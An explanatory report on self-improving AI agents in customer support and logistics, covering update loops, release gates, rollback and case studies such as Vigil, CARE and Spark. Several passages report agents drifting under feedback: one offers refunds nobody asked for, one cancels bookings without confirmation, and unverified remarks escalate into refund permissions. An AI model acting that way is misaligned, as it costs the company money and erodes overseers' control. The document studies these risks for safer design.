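# Self-improving AI in logistics and customer support: how it changes itself, how it fails, and what a company needs before trusting it

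## How a system that changes itself at work is built

A self-improving system is software that uses records of its own work to make lasting changes to how it works. In logistics, it plans delivery routes, forecasts demand or orders stock. In customer support, it answers questions, looks up orders and issues refunds. Many of these systems are AI agents. An agent runs a large language model (a program trained on text that produces text) in a loop, where the model can read records and call other software, for instance to cancel an order. Other systems contain no language model, only a forecasting formula or a program that assigns jobs to vans. Every such system has a decision rule, which maps a situation to an action and can be a formula, program code or a trained model.

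A system described as self-improving may not actually improve. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites a test in which procedures written by people raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while procedures written by language models brought no measurable gain. Apparent gains can also be due to chance. A language model may answer the same question differently on two runs, so a small change of wording can seem to help in one test but not when someone repeats it. *AskALCF* (2026), which describes a support assistant for users of a supercomputing centre, notes this problem.

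### What counts as an update

An update is a change in the system's behaviour that outlasts the case that prompted it. Suppose a route planner is told that a road is closed and sends a van round it. If it would plan the original route again tomorrow from the same map, it has only reacted to the closure. If it stores the fact that the road closes every market day and plans around that from then on, it has made an update.

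*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) expresses this distinction in symbols, writing an agent at time t as a pair (θ, Σ). θ is the model's weights, the numbers inside a trained model that determine its output. Σ is everything around the model, meaning its instructions, memory, tools and control logic. X is passing state, such as a half-finished plan or the conversation so far, which the system normally discards when the task ends. Rerouting the van alters X, so it does not count as self-improvement, which requires a durable change to θ or Σ. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the step that makes such a change as a function that takes the agent's current parts, the record of what it did and the feedback it received, and returns the new set of parts.

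Ordinary software updates also last, so a lasting change alone does not make a system self-improving. Google engineers built a model that predicts how long a customer's virtual machine will run, and compiled it into Borg, the scheduler that assigns computing work to Google's machines. According to *LAVA* (2024), they ship the model with regular releases of the scheduler and could update it weekly, though its accuracy stays high for at least a month. The model is trained on records of past work and changes what the scheduler does, but people decide when to retrain it and what to retrain. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) define a self-improvement step as one in which the platform derives the change from its own agents' records and no person writes it. The system still counts as self-improving if a person approves the change.

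### Two invented examples

Two examples with fixed numbers recur below. Both are inventions and describe no real company.

The depot runs 12 vans and restocks one product. Daily demand for that product is 80, 100 or 120 crates with equal probability, and averages 100. Planning software decides how many crates to order and which van takes which delivery. The software is not given the three possible values or their odds, so it has to estimate demand from its records.

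The help desk handles 10,000 conversations a day. Of these, 8% end in a refund averaging $20, so the desk pays 800 refunds a day, totaling $16,000. An AI agent answers customers under company rules, the written procedures that cover, among other things, who may receive a refund. It can also pass a conversation to a human employee (a hand-off).

### Once round the loop

The system first does its job and records what happened. In customer support, it records the conversation, the agent's calls to other software and any refunds the agent issued. In logistics, it records the order, the sales and the time each van arrived.

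Then something has to judge the result. The system learns from an outcome signal, a recorded result such as a rating, a sale or an on-time delivery. Where no such result is recorded, a company can use a judge model, a language model that grades another system's work. Both examples show how easily this step goes wrong. Demand at the depot reaches 120 crates on all three days in one out of every 27 three-day stretches, purely by chance. A planner that took such a run as proof of growth and fixed its order at 120 would from then on buy 20 more crates a day than customers want on average. At the help desk, a refund pleases customers whether or not they deserved it. Shao and colleagues describe a service agent whose memory links refunds with good feedback, until it offers refunds to customers who never asked for them.

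The system uses the judged records to propose a change. Wang and Qi, who work at the software company Uniphore, describe how their platform sorts failures by type, such as a wrong sequence of tool calls or outdated knowledge, and matches each failure to a part of the agent that a change might repair. In their running example, the records show that an airline agent cancels bookings without asking the customer, so the platform adds the line "confirm before any cancellation" to the agent's instructions. The changed agent is the candidate version, and the agent now serving customers is the live version.

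The candidate must then pass a test, often against simulated customers, orders or traffic. OpenAI's developer guide *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* recommends turning feedback on earlier runs into tests that later candidates must also take. The release gate is the set of conditions a candidate must meet to go live. In *AskALCF*, the cases that the change was meant to fix must improve, and a set of control cases must stay stable. On Wang and Qi's platform, nothing goes live if the evaluation fails or cannot run.

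After release, the company watches the new live version and, if it does harm, rolls it back, restoring an earlier version together with the memory, settings and code that version used. Meanwhile, the new version produces the records for the next turn of the loop. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn's support agent usually completes this loop once a week.

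A piece of information can gain authority as it moves through the system. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how an observation becomes evidence, then an instruction, then workflow policy, and finally permission to use a tool. At a help desk, a customer might remark that the shop "always" refunds broken mugs. The agent refunds this one and gets a good rating. A later update turns the refund and rating into a note that mug refunds satisfy customers, and another removes the photo check for mugs because it slows refunds down. Each step looks small, but together they let an unverified remark change who gets a refund, without anyone having decided that it should.

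### The parts that can change

Surveys divide the system in different ways. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) lists the model, its context, its tools and its architecture, while *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) separates the model's weights from context, memory, skills (reusable procedures, often with code attached) and the code that runs the agent. For a depot or a help desk, seven parts are worth distinguishing.

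| Part | An update to it | Can a person read the change? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Further training of the help desk's model on past conversations | No; it is spread over a vast set of numbers | Switch back to the old weights, if someone kept them |
| Memory (notes or past cases that the system stores and reads again in similar cases) | A note that late parcels call for an apology first | Yes, entry by entry, though not easily across thousands | Restore the earlier set of entries |
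| Prompts and instructions | "Confirm before any cancellation" | Yes | Write back the old text |
| Tools | A revised program for looking up orders | Yes, for a programmer | Restore the old program and its description |
| Workflow | Hand-off after two failed answers instead of three | Yes | Restore the old sequence |
| Forecast settings | More weight on last week's sales at the depot | The number, yes; its effect shows only in a trial run | Restore the old number |
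| Scheduling code | A new rule for choosing the next van | Yes, for a programmer | Restore the old code |

The clearest distinction is between changes to the model's weights and changes to the rest of the system. Ren and colleagues describe changes outside the weights as typically faster and easier to reverse, and changes to the weights as slower, more expensive and more stable.

AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which language models propose variants of a program and an automatic scorer selects among them. It rewrote the rule that Borg, Google's cluster scheduler, uses to rank machines. AlphaEvolve tested the variants in a simulator built from snapshots of past workloads, and the resulting rule now runs across Google's whole fleet, according to *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026). That survey compares five systems that score their candidates in simulators or similar test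 set-ups, and only AlphaEvolve has a reported production deployment.

An expert can compare code of this kind with what the trade already knows. In *Learning Virtual Machine Scheduling in Cloud Computing through Language Agents* (2025), the researchers read the rules that a language model had written and recognised several as old packing principles, such as leaving as little unused space on a machine as possible, while others were new. But reading a rule does not show that it works. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) makes this point about a method that stores an agent's routines as plain text, which a reviewer can audit, but does not check whether they hold beyond the tasks they came from. Chen and colleagues also report on attacks in which a skill's written description doesn't match what its code does, so a manager who reads only the description approves code that does something else.

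Whether a change can be undone depends less on which part changed than on whether anyone kept the old version. Wang and Qi tested this with an agent that serves simulated airline customers. They changed the agent's instructions and then undid the change in two ways. When they put back a saved copy of the old text, 95% of the test tasks ended as they had before the change, which is also how often two runs of an unchanged agent agree. When they hid the old text and had the software write its own undo, the three attempts matched the original on 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks, compared with 98% for an unchanged agent on the same tasks. The experiment covers one kind of change in one simulated setting, and the three attempts were close rewrites of one another. Still, the practical lesson is to keep the old version of everything, including the weights, which is easy to do. Chen and colleagues warn that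 a faulty skill in a library shared by several agents can spread before anyone withdraws it, so shared material needs more care.

Even a perfect rollback does not undo what the update has already done. While Wang and Qi's changes were live, they altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond ordinary run-to-run variation. About as many tasks went from failure to success as from success to failure, so the average score hardly changed, and anyone watching only that score would have missed the effect. At the help desk, an update that raised the refund rate from 8% to 9% would produce 100 extra refunds a day. After a week the company would have paid out an extra $14,000, which it would not recover by restoring the old instructions.

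### Bounded and open-ended self-improvement

Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of self-improvement. Bounded self-improvement improves a system against a fixed external standard. Open-ended self-improvement can also change the standard, or the machinery that produces the improvements. For example, a help desk system that revises its agent's instructions is bounded while people keep the grading scheme and the refund rules fixed, but becomes open-ended if it may also rewrite the grading scheme. A system can most easily become open-ended when it edits its own code, since, as *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* observes, it may be able to edit the part that carries out updates.

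One reason to let the standard change is that products and policies change, so a test written in spring may reward the wrong answers by autumn. Chen and colleagues count at least five independent projects from 2026 that revise the evaluator along with the system it evaluates, but they consider it unsettled whether this avoids the risk of a system confirming its own mistakes. A simpler option is for people at the company to revise the standard. The help desk then remains bounded, because the system does not choose what it is graded on.

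A bounded system can still have the wrong objective. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's classification takes the objective as given, so it does not cover whether that objective is the right one. A help desk graded only on customer ratings is bounded, but it could still drift towards refunding everyone, at a cost of $200,000 a day instead of $16,000.

### How far people are involved

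The same survey distinguishes three degrees of human involvement by who validates an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each update. With a human on the loop, the system generates and scores its own updates, while people audit the results and control release. In a closed loop, the system makes, approves and applies updates without human review. Nearly all the work Chen and colleagues surveyed is bounded and has a human on the loop. Their collection is a sample and includes company practice only where companies have published it.

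In *AskALCF*, reviewers have authority over every change that reaches users. In *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a person approves each release of a food-delivery support agent. Salesforce claims that customers of its agent software can require human approval at any stage they choose.

A company can let some kinds of change go live unattended and require a person's approval for others. Wang and Qi argue that repairing agents by hand, from reading the records to deploying the fix, does not scale with the number of agents a platform hosts. Even so, they let a change go live unattended only if the old version is stored and someone has measured how reliable the automatic check is. On their platform, edits to instructions, tools and skills may meet these conditions. Weight updates wait for a person, even though the platform keeps the old weights, because they are checked by a kind of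 judge model that Wang and Qi had seen fail without raising an error.

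## How a customer-support agent learns from its conversations

A failed conversation seldom shows what the support agent should have done, so the agent needs to get the right answer from another source before it can learn from the failure. That source can be an employee who solved the case, a later verdict or correction, or another model. Published systems differ in which source they use and in how much of the agent they change. The smallest updates add entries to a knowledge base, larger ones build up a memory, and the largest train new weights.

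### New knowledge entries from human answers

Before answering, most support agents search a collection of documents for passages that match the customer's question and add them to the language model's input, a method known as retrieval. An update to the agent can therefore be as small as one new passage in the collection.

*Help Without Being Asked* (Liu, He and Zhang, 2026) describes a system of this kind called Vigil, which ByteDance runs on its cloud platform, Volcano Engine. Vigil joins a conversation when it is handed to a human employee, the point at which many AI support agents drop out. It follows the chat and checks whether each new customer message contains a question it can handle. If so, it searches its knowledge base and posts an answer on a separate card, with links to its sources and an "Accept" button. If it finds too little information, it doesn't answer.

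Because Vigil stays in the chat until the end, it also has a record of how the employee solved the problem. If Vigil had no answer, it stores the employee's solution as a question and answer. It stores its own answer when someone clicks "Accept", and it takes in documents that employees link to in the chat. New entries take effect quickly. In June 2025, a failed machine disrupted one customer's service, and the engineers worked out a temporary fix in the chat. When another customer reported the same failure later that day, Vigil posted the fix before an employee stepped in.

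When nobody accepts an answer from Vigil, a language model compares it with what the employee said next, then keeps, deletes or updates the entries the answer was based on. In July 2025, for example, Vigil had learned that a certain upload error disappears if the customer encodes the file name differently. A second customer with the same error did not accept this advice. The language model found that this customer was using a version of a software library with a known bug, and added that condition to the entry.

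Vigil has no "Reject" button, because people reject answers for different reasons, such as a broken link, and often ignore the buttons. Early versions relied on clicks alone and threw away useful entries. The review avoids this, but it treats silence as success and keeps an entry if nobody returns to the topic. Suppose the invented help desk used the same rule, and its agent wrongly told a customer that sale items are never refundable. The customer might leave without objecting, and the false entry would stay. Liu and colleagues point out that an entry comes up for review again whenever Vigil uses it, but this helps only if a later customer or employee objects.

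By January 16, 2026, after ten months, Vigil had processed 131,433 support conversations, collected 272,325 knowledge entries and posted 136,234 answers. That is almost 900 new entries a day, more than most companies could ask a person to read, so the quality of the knowledge base depends heavily on the automatic review. In a test on 300 conversations, a judge model marked 59.1% of answers correct with the full system, 40.9% without the review step and 15.4% with the language model alone.

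The comparison favors Vigil because the bare model had no access to ByteDance's own knowledge. It shows that a knowledge base helps, but not that one compiled by software is as good as one that employees maintain. The paper also doesn't report whether the team removed entries learned from the 300 test conversations before the test. Even the full system gave a wrong answer about two times in five, which is tolerable mainly because an employee is in the chat to correct it.

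*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes software at Airbnb that drafts replies for human support staff. For each case, it shows an employee two drafts in random order. The employee marks the better one, says whether they used it and why, rates the documents it drew on, and names any knowledge the system lacked. Forty employees did this for more than 5,000 cases, at about 11 cases a day each.

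The timing of these notes mattered only for the question about missing knowledge. In a follow-up experiment with about 2,000 cases, reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the notes employees made on this question during the conversation, but with only 63.9% of those made afterwards. Each of the four questions typically took one to two minutes, so answering them all for 11 cases took about an hour a day. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless report that these employees were about as productive as those who made no notes, but warn that the study was short and that people may tire of the extra work.

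### Memory with fixed weights

Airbnb's system and Vigil learn from an employee who is working on the same case. An agent that works alone gets less help, though it may find out afterwards whether the case ended well, or someone may tell it what it should have done. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) compares these two kinds of feedback. All three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they tested.

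Spark stores short rules of the form "when this happens, do that" and never changes the model's weights. The agent searches the rules during a conversation but can write new ones only after the conversation ends. This delay keeps it from storing a mistake before it has any feedback.

The weaker grade of feedback is a verdict, a single bit indicating whether the case ended correctly. The stronger grade is a correction, which gives the agent the full sequence of correct actions after a failure. Suppose the help desk's agent refuses a refund for a broken mug, and an employee later overturns the decision. With only a verdict, the agent learns that the outcome was wrong, but not whether it should have asked for a photo, offered a replacement or paid the $20. With a correction, it learns that it should have asked for a photo and then issued the refund. In the experiment, an agent that fails and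 gets only a verdict is therefore allowed to store what to avoid, but not what to do instead.

The test used 97 banking tasks from τ-bench, a public benchmark in which a language model plays the customer and software checks whether the bank's database ended up in the right state. The agent had to find the bank's rules in about 700 documents. Tablan and colleagues ran every task four times under three conditions: no memory, memory with verdicts, and memory with corrections. All three versions could search the documents, and both memories started empty.

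With Mistral Large, a model whose weights are public, the agent succeeded in 6.4% of conversations without memory, 10.3% with verdicts and 17.0% with corrections. The three versions started close together, solving six, five and nine of the 97 tasks, in that order, on the first attempt. By the fourth attempt, the version with verdicts solved 14 and the version with corrections solved 23. With Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, the agent succeeded in 24.8% of conversations without memory and 39.7% with corrections. To save money, Tablan and colleagues did not test Claude Sonnet 5 with verdicts alone.

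The agent learned to solve more tasks from corrections than from verdicts, but it solved them less reliably. After solving a task, the Mistral agent solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time if it had learned from verdicts and 65% of the time if it had learned from corrections. A likely reason is that an agent with only verdicts keeps solutions it found itself, while corrections also give it solutions it could not have found and does not always apply properly. A company would miss this difference if it counted only how many kinds of case its agent had ever solved.

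The agent may have merely stored the answers, since it saw each task four times and the corrections contained the solution. Tablan and colleagues argue that it must still recognise when a rule applies, because the simulated customer talks differently each time. They also gave each model the memory the other had built. Mistral Large rose to 28.9% and Claude Sonnet 5 to 31.4%, which would be unlikely if the notes were usable only by the model that wrote them.

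But the exchange used the same 97 tasks, so it does not show that the lessons help with new ones. The agent's first attempts suggest that they did not help much. It tried every task once before repeating any, so late in the first round its memory already held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet its first-round results were about the same as without memory. Tablan and colleagues think this is because most tasks in the benchmark depend on a rule of their own. A help desk whose 800 daily refunds include many similar cases could still benefit, but the experiment gives little reason to expect help with an unfamiliar problem.

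Each condition also ran only once, and the feedback was free of errors. A real help desk would have to infer that feedback from ratings or reopened complaints, which can be wrong.

### Training new weights

A knowledge entry or stored rule helps only if the agent finds it at the right moment. Training costs more, but it can change how the model behaves without the agent having to look anything up.

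Airbnb also uses notes that its employees make during live work to train three models: one searches for documents, another ranks them, and a third writes the reply. Updates now take weeks instead of three months. After training, 70.8% of the relevant documents appeared among the first 75 search results, up from 63.4%, and the share of correct replies rose from 85.1% to 88.2%. The older method, training on notes that people made separately from live work, achieved roughly half of this improvement, raising the two figures to 67.0% and 86.8%.

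The choice of notes also affected what the model learned. When Zhao and colleagues trained the writing model on the drafts that employees preferred, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but it cited the right documents less often. When they used only the preferred drafts that employees had also adopted, helpfulness rose only to 0.718, but the model cited the right documents more often than before training. People may like a reply that reads well but relies on the wrong source, and whether they decide to use it is a stricter test of the reply.

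### CARE: from a failed conversation to new weights

Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan, trains its support agent on the agent's own mistakes instead. Its system, CARE, serves customers in seven regions, including Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Hong Kong. Keeta wanted to replace GPT-5.4, the OpenAI model that answered its customers, with a smaller model of its own that would keep learning after release.

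The Keeta team started from a public model with 31 billion weights and trained it to imitate recorded conversations, mostly GPT-5.4's. This raised the share of simulated cases it handled correctly from 79.0% to 93.0%. But the share of conversations with a confirmed fault also rose, from 5.59% to 6.42%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Jiang and colleagues conclude that imitation teaches a model the procedure, but not how to avoid the errors it makes when acting on its own. The next five updates were meant to fix this.

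#### Finding the failures

An outside model continuously inspects the agent's live conversations. It ranks them by how suspicious they look, then picks the most suspicious, plus some borderline and some apparently harmless ones, to help find new kinds of failure. For each conversation it picks, it describes what the customer wanted, what the agent did and which company rules applied. An independent reviewer then challenges this account. Neither step has access to customer ratings or the name of the agent version, since either could bias the verdict. Only confirmed failures move on to the next stage, so the count of bad cases is a lower bound.

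Two refund conversations from August 1, 2026 show why a quick look is not enough to judge whether the agent failed. In one, the agent never told a frustrated customer where his refund was, and the order card on his screen named the wrong restaurant. The inspection still judged the agent's behaviour correct, because the lookup tool had found no order and company rules then allow the agent only to ask the customer to pick one. In the other, a customer had paid for an order that was never confirmed, and the agent looked up an older order from a different restaurant. When the customer corrected it, the agent acknowledged the mistake but then showed a card for the same old order. The inspection confirmed this as a failure.

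#### Deciding what was at fault

A failed conversation is not always the model's fault. CARE therefore assigns each confirmed failure to a cause before anyone trains on it.

| Where the fault lies | Evidence for it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Given the same rules and working tools, it makes the same wrong decision again | The case can become training material |
| Company rules or instructions | The text is wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent | Staff revise the text |
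| A tool or the software around the model | Data arrive in the wrong form, or a request goes to the wrong place | Engineers repair the software |
| The judge | The verdict lacks support, or reviewers disagree | The team recalibrates the judge and discards the verdict |
| Infrastructure | A timeout, a missing file or a failed write | Staff restore the service; the case does not count for or against quality |

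In the conversation about the unconfirmed order, the lookup tool had also returned the old order, so the tool may have contributed to the error. If the earliest error came from a tool, CARE sends the case to the engineers and does not train on it, even if the model made mistakes later. Otherwise the model might learn to work around a broken tool and keep doing so after the engineers have fixed it.

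Where possible, the system replays the case and changes the model, the rules and the tools one at a time. If this does not isolate the cause, the case stays unresolved. Jiang and colleagues do not report how often the system identifies the right cause, and they acknowledge that wrong attributions carry over into training.

#### Repairing one decision

CARE next cuts the conversation at the model's first wrong decision and uses all the information available to the agent at that point as the training input. It leaves out the rest of the conversation, because a better decision would have led to a different one.

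An outside model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then writes the smallest repair that would correct the decision. The repair may change only that reply or action. It must follow the company rules in force at the time and use only information the agent could have had. Suppose a status tool shows that a courier has not yet picked up an order, and the agent tells the customer that the kitchen is still preparing the food. The repair may remove this unsupported claim, but it may not add an order status that became known later. Otherwise, the agent would learn to state facts it cannot know. A separate verifier must approve every repair before it is used for training.

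The team also limits near-duplicates, keeping at most two examples of the same repeated request for a human. The fifth update used only 280 repairs. Some came from cases handled under older company rules. The team kept each of these with the rules that applied at the time, so that the model would learn to follow whatever rules it receives. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether mixing rule versions has this effect.

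#### Learning from a better-informed copy

The training method is self-distillation, in which a model (the student) learns from a copy of itself (the teacher). The teacher is frozen at the start of the update. Both receive the same input, but only the teacher also receives the diagnosis and the verified repair.

The student writes a reply to the input. At each token (a word or part of a word), both models assign a probability to every token that could come next. Because the teacher has the repair in its input, it tends to give more weight to continuations that fit the repair. The loss is a number that measures how far apart the two models are, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce it:

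loss at one token = max(0, Σ q(v) · [ln q(v) − ln p(v)])

Here q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the 32 tokens that the teacher considers most likely. The loss is zero where the two models give the same probabilities. Suppose the student has written "Your order is" and gives "being" (as in "being prepared") a probability of 0.8 and "waiting" a probability of 0.1. The teacher gives "being" 0.1 and "waiting" 0.8, and the models agree on every other token. The loss is then 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.46, and training raises the student's probability for "waiting". Since the sum covers only 32 tokens, it can fall below zero when the student gives those tokens more total probability than the teacher does. The max(0, …) then sets the loss to zero, so training does not push the student any further.

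The final loss is the average over all tokens in the batch. Most of a reply has nothing to do with the mistake, so the two models largely agree on those tokens and training changes little there. Limiting the change matters when there are only a few hundred examples, and two variants that trained on the repairs as fixed texts failed.

The team also decided not to train the model directly on customer satisfaction. Most customers leave no rating, and those who leave one may be reacting to a late courier or cold food.

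#### What the five updates achieved

Jiang and colleagues tested every version on the same 559 simulated cases. Simulation accuracy is the share of cases in which the agent took the required steps, did nothing forbidden and reached the right outcome. The outside model then checked the same conversations for faults, including those of tone and language, so a case can count as correct and still contain a confirmed fault.

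| Version | Confirmed bad cases | Simulation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Public model, before training | 5.59% | 79.0% |
| After imitation | 6.42% | 93.0% |
| Update 1 | 4.35% | 93.1% |
| Update 2 | 4.72% | 94.6% |
| Update 3 | 4.47% | 95.3% |
| Update 4 | 4.11% | 95.2% |
| Update 5 | 1.97% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.4, the model to be replaced | 4.60% | 96.8% |

After five updates, Keeta's model had fewer than half as many confirmed bad cases as GPT-5.4, but it still handled fewer cases correctly. Nearly all of the drop in bad cases came with the first and fifth updates, and the fifth also lowered simulation accuracy by about one percentage point, or six cases.

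These percentages represent small numbers of conversations. The final 1.97% is 11 conversations, so a few different verdicts would change it noticeably, and Jiang and colleagues give no margins of error. Engineers also changed the software around the model between versions, which may account for part of the improvement. The inspection that counts bad cases also follows the same procedure that selects failures for training. The team keeps the two sets of cases apart, but the model could still be learning to avoid the faults this inspection detects, while others go uncounted.

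#### What "self" leaves out

CARE improves itself in a limited sense. The model learns from its own mistakes, with a copy of itself as the teacher. An outside model finds the failures, diagnoses them and writes the repairs. People fix the tools and the company rules, and a person approves each release after a simulation test and a comparison test with live customers.

Jiang and colleagues chose this division because a model that diagnoses its own failures may reinforce its own errors. The division also means that Keeta still depends on an outside model for every update, even if it stops using GPT-5.4 to answer customers. The researchers suggest that the model could one day propose its own repairs, but they would leave inspection, attribution and verification to outside models.

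### What the commercial products change

A company can buy such a system instead of building one. Decagon, which sells customer-support agents, offers Duet Autopilot, a product that uses records of live conversations to propose changes to a client's agent. According to Decagon, Autopilot tests each change on the conversation that revealed the problem, on older cases the agent must still handle correctly, and on a selected set of typical conversations. If a change fails, Autopilot revises it until it passes, although a pass after many attempts is weaker evidence that the change works than a pass on the first. Someone at the client company then receives the exact changes and the test results, and must approve the changes before they go live.

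Decagon also says that reviewers' corrections change how Autopilot itself works. This moves Autopilot towards open-ended self-improvement. In its announcement, Decagon claims that agents therefore improve "exponentially", but it gives no measurements over time. The main result it reports is that Autopilot passed 93% of the diagnostic tasks on DuetBench, Decagon's own benchmark. The announcement names no outside evaluator, and the first clients are still measuring the effect on their own customers.

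*Kore.ai launches Autoloop to keep tuning enterprise AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that Kore.ai's Autoloop goes further, writing the first version of an agent and its tests from a company's existing procedures. The company sets goals for measures such as task completion, adherence to its rules and cost, and Autoloop scores every proposed change against all of them. Once the agent is live, Autoloop traces a failure to one part of the agent's blueprint and rewrites only that part. Because the agent and its tests come from the same procedures, a misread procedure could affect both, and the agent would then pass its tests despite the mistake. Kore.ai describes the adjustments as automatic, so a buyer should ask whether anyone approves a rewrite before it reaches customers. Salesforce says it leaves this choice to its clients.

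All of these accounts come from the vendors themselves, so none is an independent check. The published studies have a similar weakness, because ByteDance, Airbnb, Keeta and The Memory Company each tested their own systems. But the studies describe their methods and report some unflattering results. The Memory Company has released its test software and data, and ByteDance has released an open-source version of Vigil, so outsiders can examine at least part of that work.

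## How a logistics system revises its forecasts and schedules

A planning system can usually check a forecast without human input by comparing it with the day's sales or the van's arrival time. Decisions are harder to check, because a system that sends a van along one route has no arrival time for the other. Logistics companies therefore rely heavily on simulation, replaying past demand or orders to calculate what a different decision would have cost.

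| Update | What goes in | What changes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-estimated forecast or travel time | Recent sales or arrival times | A stored estimate, such as 20 minutes for one trip | Different plans from the same planner |
| Retuned setting | Records of shortages, leftovers and delays, with a cost for each | One number, such as the spare time in each van's schedule | Plans with more or less room for error |
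| Rule learned by reinforcement learning | Months of past demand, replayed in a simulator | The weights of a trained model | A different order or assignment in the same situation |
| Rewritten code | The existing program and a scorer built from past cases | The steps of the program | A new program, which replaces the old one if it scores better |

### Systems that only replan

A logistics system makes new plans all day, but most only respond to new facts, such as a closed road, without updating the system itself. Suppliers' descriptions often blur this distinction. In June 2026, the American freight company C.H. Robinson launched Lean AI Engineer for customers whose supply chains it manages. C.H. Robinson (2026) calls it the first AI technology that both runs a global supply chain and continually improves it. According to a statement quoted by Food Logistics, the software "adapts logic and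 influences future decisions", which would be an update. IT Brief Australia's *C.H. Robinson launches AI system for supply chains* (2026) reports only that it recommends changes. The product page, C.H. Robinson's *Lean AI Engineer*, claims that the software learns from every delivery, but most of the functions listed there are analysis, warnings and recommendations, such as combining two deliveries into one. The page doesn't describe a method for the software to change its own rules or a test of whether its later decisions were better.

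The company's figures also don't show whether the software changes its own rules. The company says the software assesses a whole supply chain in 25 to 30 minutes, a review that typically takes up to four weeks, and that its agents cut unnecessary return trips after missed pickups by 42%. Software with fixed rules could achieve both results. A buyer could ask for one example of a rule before and after a change, and the records that led to the change.

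Optilogic makes a more modest claim for Ada, which helps companies redesign their supply chains. According to Supply Chain Connect's *Supply Chain AI Shifts From Planning Tool to Decision Support*, Ada does the technical work of comparing scenarios, while planners check every output and make the final decision. This may well be useful, but Ada can do it without changing how it works.

### Forecasts and travel times

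The simplest update re-estimates a number from recent records. Suppose the depot's planner forecasts daily demand as the average of the last three days. Even while true average demand stays at 100 crates, this forecast moves up and down by chance, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of about 9 crates. Averaging over 30 days reduces the spread to about 3 crates, but the forecast reacts more slowly. If demand rose permanently by 20 crates, the expected increase after three days would be the full 20 crates in the three-day average but only 2 in the 30-day average.

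A planner can update its travel time estimates in a similar way, for instance by moving each estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest observation. If the estimate for a trip is 20 minutes and the van takes 40, the new estimate is 22. The routing rule stays the same, but the planner may now choose different routes.

*Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a statement from 42 researchers and practitioners, describes much larger forecasting models that can draw on hundreds of variables, such as promotions and the weather, and that companies can retrain frequently. It also warns that a better forecast does not always lead to a proportionally better decision. Suppose the depot's supplier ships only full pallets of 20 crates, and the planner rounds its forecast to the nearest pallet. Improving the forecast from 108 to 101 crates makes no difference, because the planner orders 100 either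 way. But a change from 109 to 111 adds a whole pallet, raising the order from 100 crates to 120.

One remedy is to train the forecasting model to minimize the cost of decisions based on its forecasts, instead of the forecast error. This takes more computing power. It can also make the forecasts harder to interpret, because the forecast that leads to the cheapest order may not be the most accurate prediction of demand.

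### Safety stock and slack

Even when the average forecast is accurate, the depot runs short on days when customers want 120 crates. Companies therefore hold extra stock, called safety stock, for days of high demand. Similarly, slack is spare time in a schedule that absorbs delays. A system can adjust the amount of either based on its records.

The right amount of stock depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If the depot starts every day with 100 crates, it misses 6.7 sales a day on average and has 6.7 crates left over. If it starts with 120, it never runs short but has an average of 20 crates left over. Stocking 120 therefore prevents 6.7 missed sales a day but leaves 13.3 more crates unsold, so it saves money only if a missed sale costs more than twice as much as a leftover crate. If the system has the wrong costs, it can choose the wrong level even when its records of demand are accurate.

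*Contextual Bandits for Evaluating and Improving Inventory Control Policies* (2023), by Foster, Jia and Madeka, who all work for Amazon, proposes a way to check an ordering rule without replacing it. The method tests whether changing a small fraction of the rule's past orders would have brought materially more reward. If so, an algorithm can occasionally adjust the rule's orders. The paper supports the method with proofs and empirical studies. But the test can only take account of events that have happened, and the most expensive events may be rare.

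For example, each of the depot's 12 vans has 30 minutes of slack in its daily schedule. Most days the vans do not need it, so an update cuts it to 5 minutes. This saves 5 van-hours a day, worth $200 at $40 an hour. But on one day in ten, a 30-minute delay that the old schedule would have absorbed makes 30 deliveries late, at a cost of $100 each. That $3,000 loss averages $300 a day, so the update loses the depot a net $100 a day.

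This may not show up in the records. The probability that ten days pass without such a delay is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The depot would then record $2,000 in savings and no late deliveries, so the harmful update would look like a success.

A longer trial helps less than one might expect. Over 29 days, the chance of no delay falls below 5%, but even with one delay the update would still appear to have saved $2,800. The chance of at most one delay is about 20%, so about one in five 29-day trials would make the harmful update look beneficial.

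The planner could learn more from the vans' delays than from late deliveries. As long as each van had 30 minutes of slack, its delays never made a delivery late, so the slack looks useless if the planner counts only late deliveries. The vans' arrival times show how often they fell behind, and the depot may have years of them. The planner could test the shorter slack against these records to find which deliveries would have been late, before any customer had to wait.

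### Ordering rules learned by reinforcement learning

A system can also learn the whole rule for placing orders instead of adjusting one number in it. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. If a retailer assumes that its orders do not affect how many customers want a product, it can test orders against past demand instead of risking bad ones in real stores, calculating the sales, shortages and leftovers that each would have produced.

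Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, describe how Alibaba uses this method to restock the products it sells on Tmall, its online shopping platform. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba. For each product and warehouse, a neural network receives the current stock and 190 other inputs, such as the supplier's delivery time and upcoming promotions. The software uses the network's output to set a target for total stock, and then calculates the order:

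order = max(target − stock on hand and on the way, 0)

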